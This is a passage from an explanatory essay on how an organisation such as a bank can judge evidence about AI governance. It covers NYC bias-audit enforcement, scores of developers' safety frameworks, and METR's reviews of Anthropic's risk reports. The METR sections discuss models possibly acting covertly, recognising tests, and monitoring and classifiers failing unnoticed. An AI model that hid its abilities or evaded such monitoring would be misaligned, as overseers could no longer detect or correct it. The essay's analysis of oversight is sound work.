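The size of this improvement comes from the 0.90 in the formula, so it is weaker evidence for mature governance than it looks. With 0.45 instead, the gap at the top level would be 41%. The formula also explains why a ban achieves little, because a company at the first level has none of the seven families in place. Bello and Hastings state that the model shows the direction of an effect rather than a measured size, and they leave empirical validation to future work. A governance team can use the model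 to think about which controls to add, but shouldn't quote the 7.5% as an empirical result.

A simple comparison of companies with and without a framework could make a good framework look harmful. Suppose a bank without a framework has 200 failures a year and notices 10% of them, while a similar bank with one has 120 failures and notices half. The first bank would record 20 failures in its incident log and the second would record 60, so a researcher who compared the logs would conclude that the framework had tripled the number of failures.

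A better study would measure failures the same way in every system. A banking group with 20 AI systems could introduce the framework for ten of them, chosen at random, and give the other ten their usual review. Testers who didn't know which systems had used the framework would then look for errors in all 20, using the same methods. With so few systems, only a large effect would be clear, but the banking group would learn more than it could from another questionnaire about its own maturity.

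### New York City's bias audits

When organisations have to publish evidence, outsiders can check what they say. New York City's Local Law 144, which the city has enforced since July 2023, requires employers to publish evidence about certain automated tools they use to hire or promote people. Before using such a tool, an employer must have an independent auditor check it for bias, post a summary of the results on its website, and notify candidates.

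For a tool that selects candidates, the auditor calculates each group's impact ratio by dividing its selection rate by the highest group's rate. If a tool selects 40% of men and 30% of women, the women's impact ratio is 0.30 / 0.40, or 0.75. Because this ratio measures how the tool behaves, the law is stricter in one respect than a process requirement. But the law sets no minimum ratio, so an employer may publish a poor result and keep using the tool.

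*Null Compliance* (Wright, Muenster and colleagues, 2024) reports that 155 student investigators searched the websites of 391 employers and found 18 audits, or about 5%, and 13 notices to candidates. The other employers hadn't necessarily broken the law. Some may not have used such tools, and others may have decided that theirs fell outside the law, which covers only tools that replace a person's judgement or substantially assist it. The title refers to the fact that an outsider can't tell these cases from a violation.

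*Enforcement of Local Law 144*, an audit published by the New York State Comptroller's office in December 2025, later examined how New York City's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection enforced the law. The department had reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance, while the comptroller's auditors looked at the same companies and found at least 17 potential cases. This suggests that outside checks, like self-reports, can mislead, since a superficial check can be nearly as reassuring as no check.

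The department had also relied on complaints but received only two in about two years. Three quarters of the auditors' test calls to the city's 311 helpline about hiring tools never reached the department. Even if the helpline had worked, a rejected applicant would rarely have known that software had scored her application, let alone that its audit was missing. A low number of complaints about the bank's assistant would be equally weak evidence.

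### Scores for 12 developers' safety frameworks

The bank also depends on assessments by the company that developed its model. Many leading developers publish a safety framework, a policy on how the company will identify and limit catastrophic risks, such as help with biological weapons or the loss of human control over AI. At a 2024 summit in Seoul, companies promised to publish such policies. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the policies of the 12 companies that had done so, while six others had not published one.

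The researchers, from the non-profit SaferAI, used 65 weighted criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. On each criterion, a framework could score from 0% for no mention to 100% for an exemplary commitment. One criterion is whether the company sets a risk tolerance, the maximum risk it will accept, expressed for example as economic damage from cyberattacks or deaths from a chemical weapon. The four dimensions in the table count equally towards the overall score.

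| Score (%) | Anthropic | OpenAI | G42 | Meta | Google DeepMind | Microsoft | Cohere | Median of all 12 | Best score on every criterion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identifying risks | 26 | 32 | 17 | 23 | 22 | 7 | 7 | 16 | 47 |
| Analysing and evaluating them | 21 | 28 | 18 | 27 | 21 | 13 | 5 | 17 | 39 |
| Treating them | 41 | 38 | 24 | 20 | 27 | 28 | 12 | 21 | 54 |
| Governance | 49 | 35 | 38 | 15 | 12 | 25 | 7 | 20 | 75 |
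| **Overall** | **34** | **33** | **24** | **21** | **20** | **18** | **8** | **18** | **54** |

The last column shows the scores of a hypothetical company that copied the best available practice for each criterion. It would score 75% in governance, while the median developer scores 20%. Governance covers questions such as who makes decisions, who may challenge them and who audits the results. Companies in other industries solved many of these problems long ago, yet seven of the 12 developers scored zero for involving internal auditors, and the median score for having an executive responsible for risk was also zero.

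The developers did worst at noticing risks that nobody has listed, which governance teams also find hard. None scored above 10% for a process to discover new kinds of risk. All scored below 25% for defining a risk tolerance, because they tended to use words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without a measurable condition. The bank, by contrast, wrote down a limit of 20 wrong statements a month about fees.

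These percentages are not reliable measurements of safety. A company may do more or less than its documents describe. Stelling and colleagues give the example of xAI, which released Grok 4 without a model card although it had committed to sharing evaluation results. Their criteria also cover only whether a commitment exists, not how good it is, so a developer could score well for a danger threshold set far too high.

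The scores also depend on judgement. One researcher made the first assessment of each criterion, and two others reviewed all the scores until few disagreements remained. That makes the scores consistent, but it doesn't show how closely a separate team would match them. Small choices can also decide the order. Meta is a point ahead of Google DeepMind, but the two would tie if the researchers left out governance. AI Lab Watch, which rates companies on more than their published frameworks, gives Google DeepMind 20% and Meta 5%.

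SaferAI has a stake in the result. It helped write G42's framework, which came third, and one of the researchers led the earlier work that supplied the benchmark. The researchers disclose the G42 connection and publish the quotations and reasoning behind all 780 scores, so readers can check any of them.

A developer might object most strongly to losing points for phrases such as "may consider", since nobody yet knows which safeguards a future model will need. Firm commitments can also be expensive, because California's law on advanced AI allows fines of up to $1 million for each violation of a developer's own framework. This gives the developer's lawyers a reason to prefer vague wording.

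This objection is a reasonable defence of flexibility, but accepting it would make the document much less useful to outsiders. xAI's draft framework contained specific thresholds for dangerous capabilities. Grok 4, released in July 2025, exceeded the draft's thresholds on cyberattack tests, and the final framework, published in August, had no such thresholds. Outsiders could notice the change only because the draft had been specific.

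The scores also apply only to the policies in force at the time of the assessment. Stelling and colleagues assessed Anthropic's policy of May 2025, which the company replaced in February 2026, so a bank that quoted the 34% today would be citing a score for the old policy. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports Nathan Calvin's objection that the new version abandons Anthropic's commitment to slow down or stop on its own if it cannot show that the risks are under control. Chief executive Dario Amodei defends the change as necessary for flexibility.

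### METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports

A reviewer who sees a developer's internal evidence can answer some of the objections to scoring documents. In August 2026 Anthropic published a 186-page risk report on its models up to mid-July. It rated the risk of "misalignment in high-stakes settings" as low, up from very low in the previous report, according to the blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). Misalignment here means a model acting on aims its developer did not intend, and the report covers only catastrophic harm.

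Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) bases this rating on eight claims. Two of them are that the models are unlikely to have strong abilities to act covertly, and that they are very unlikely to be severely misaligned across most situations without Anthropic having noticed. Others concern the safeguards that would limit the harm if a model were misaligned. Anthropic also lists ways it could be wrong, including that models might recognise tests more often than it believes.

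METR, which had also investigated the Hugging Face attack, reviewed this part of the report. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, tended to agree that the risk was low, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, and much less because of Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. They judged the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk.

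The reason for a low rating affects how long the rating lasts. Suppose, with invented numbers, that there is a 10% chance that a model is misaligned, a 1% chance that a misaligned model could carry out a catastrophic plan, and a 50% chance that the safeguards would fail to stop it:

0.10 × 0.01 × 0.50 = 0.05%

If the next model is more capable and raises the second number to 20%, the result is 1%, twenty times as high, even with equally good training and safeguards. A rating that depends on limited ability therefore needs a new assessment for each model, whereas one that depends on good safeguards might still be valid for the new model.

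Jurkovic and colleagues call METR's review relatively lightweight and based it only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication or removed passages but did neither. After feedback, the reviewers made small changes to wording and method but did not change their conclusions. Still, a reader who sees one favourable review under such terms can't know whether a company has blocked others. Anthropic announced different terms on 15 October in *An update on independent evaluators*. Six METR employees now have access much like that of Anthropic's own staff, and Anthropic can require narrow redactions but cannot veto their reports.

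METR has also reviewed what Anthropic says about automated research and development, the risk that AI speeds up AI research beyond what people can control. The table compares METR's verdicts.

| Anthropic's report | Subject | What METR used | METR's verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2026 | Automated research | The report and non-public material | The report did not adequately support its conclusion that the risk was very low |
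| August 2026 | Misalignment | The internal version of the report | Risk probably low, mainly because of limited capabilities |
| August 2026 | Automated research | The internal version and extensive other non-public data | Risk low, but the models had plausibly crossed the early warning threshold |

When METR published an updated version of its *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* in May 2026, it expected Anthropic to revise the public report in line with the changes they had discussed. An outside review can therefore alter an assessment, which few of the other checks on paperwork have clearly done. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk was "low" but thought Anthropic might already have passed a warning threshold that should have prompted closer attention, a possibility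 that readers who look only at risk levels would miss.

### What a buyer learns from the public version

The bank's team can download Anthropic's public report but not the internal version. Examples that Anthropic withheld from the public led Jurkovic and colleagues to think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Even a careful reader who knew the subject well would have overrated the monitoring from the public report alone.

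A reviewer with more access cannot always give the buyer more evidence. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, explaining that the information could help other developers move faster. That concern is legitimate if faster progress is itself a danger. METR could state its main conclusions freely and list what it had to leave out. METR adds that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so another expert with the same access might have reached a different view.

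Cotra (2026) argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that outside reviewers need more than access. Developers don't make standardised claims about risk that an outsider could clearly confirm or refute, and researchers have no settled way to measure whether a powerful system would try to undermine human control. An accountant can check a bank's books against accounting rules, but METR has no equivalent rules and has to rely on its judgement. If only METR can see the evidence, other researchers can't use it to develop such rules.

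The reviews are useful even though they are incomplete. METR has published conclusions that were inconvenient for Anthropic, and it saw material that a customer would never get. Its verdict that the August rating was probably right gives the bank better evidence than the rating alone. Internal checks can also fail for a long time. According to the blog post on the August report, Anthropic disclosed a previously unnoticed eleven-month gap in one of its classifiers, the filters that detect dangerous requests. Someone scoring Anthropic's policy during those months would still have found the safeguard in the text.

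When the team assesses the assistant, it has to treat "low" as a rating only of the risk of catastrophe from models that existed in mid-July 2026. The rating doesn't measure how often a model invents an overdraft fee. If the supplier offers a model from November, even the catastrophe rating may no longer apply. Anthropic considers catastrophic harm less likely from customers' use of its models than from its own internal use, but it rates harm from customers' use as only "somewhat likely to be mitigated". A buyer who gives a model access to payments shouldn't assume that the developer's monitoring will catch a harmful action.

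The team could ask the supplier which model version the last outside review covered, whether the reviewer saw the unredacted evidence, and whether the supplier could have blocked publication. It could also ask which finding would have changed the rating. If the rating depends on the model not yet being capable enough to do serious harm, the bank should ask for a new assessment with every major update. If the supplier won't answer, the bank can still keep the assistant away from customers' lists of payees, since that control doesn't depend on what the redacted pages contain.
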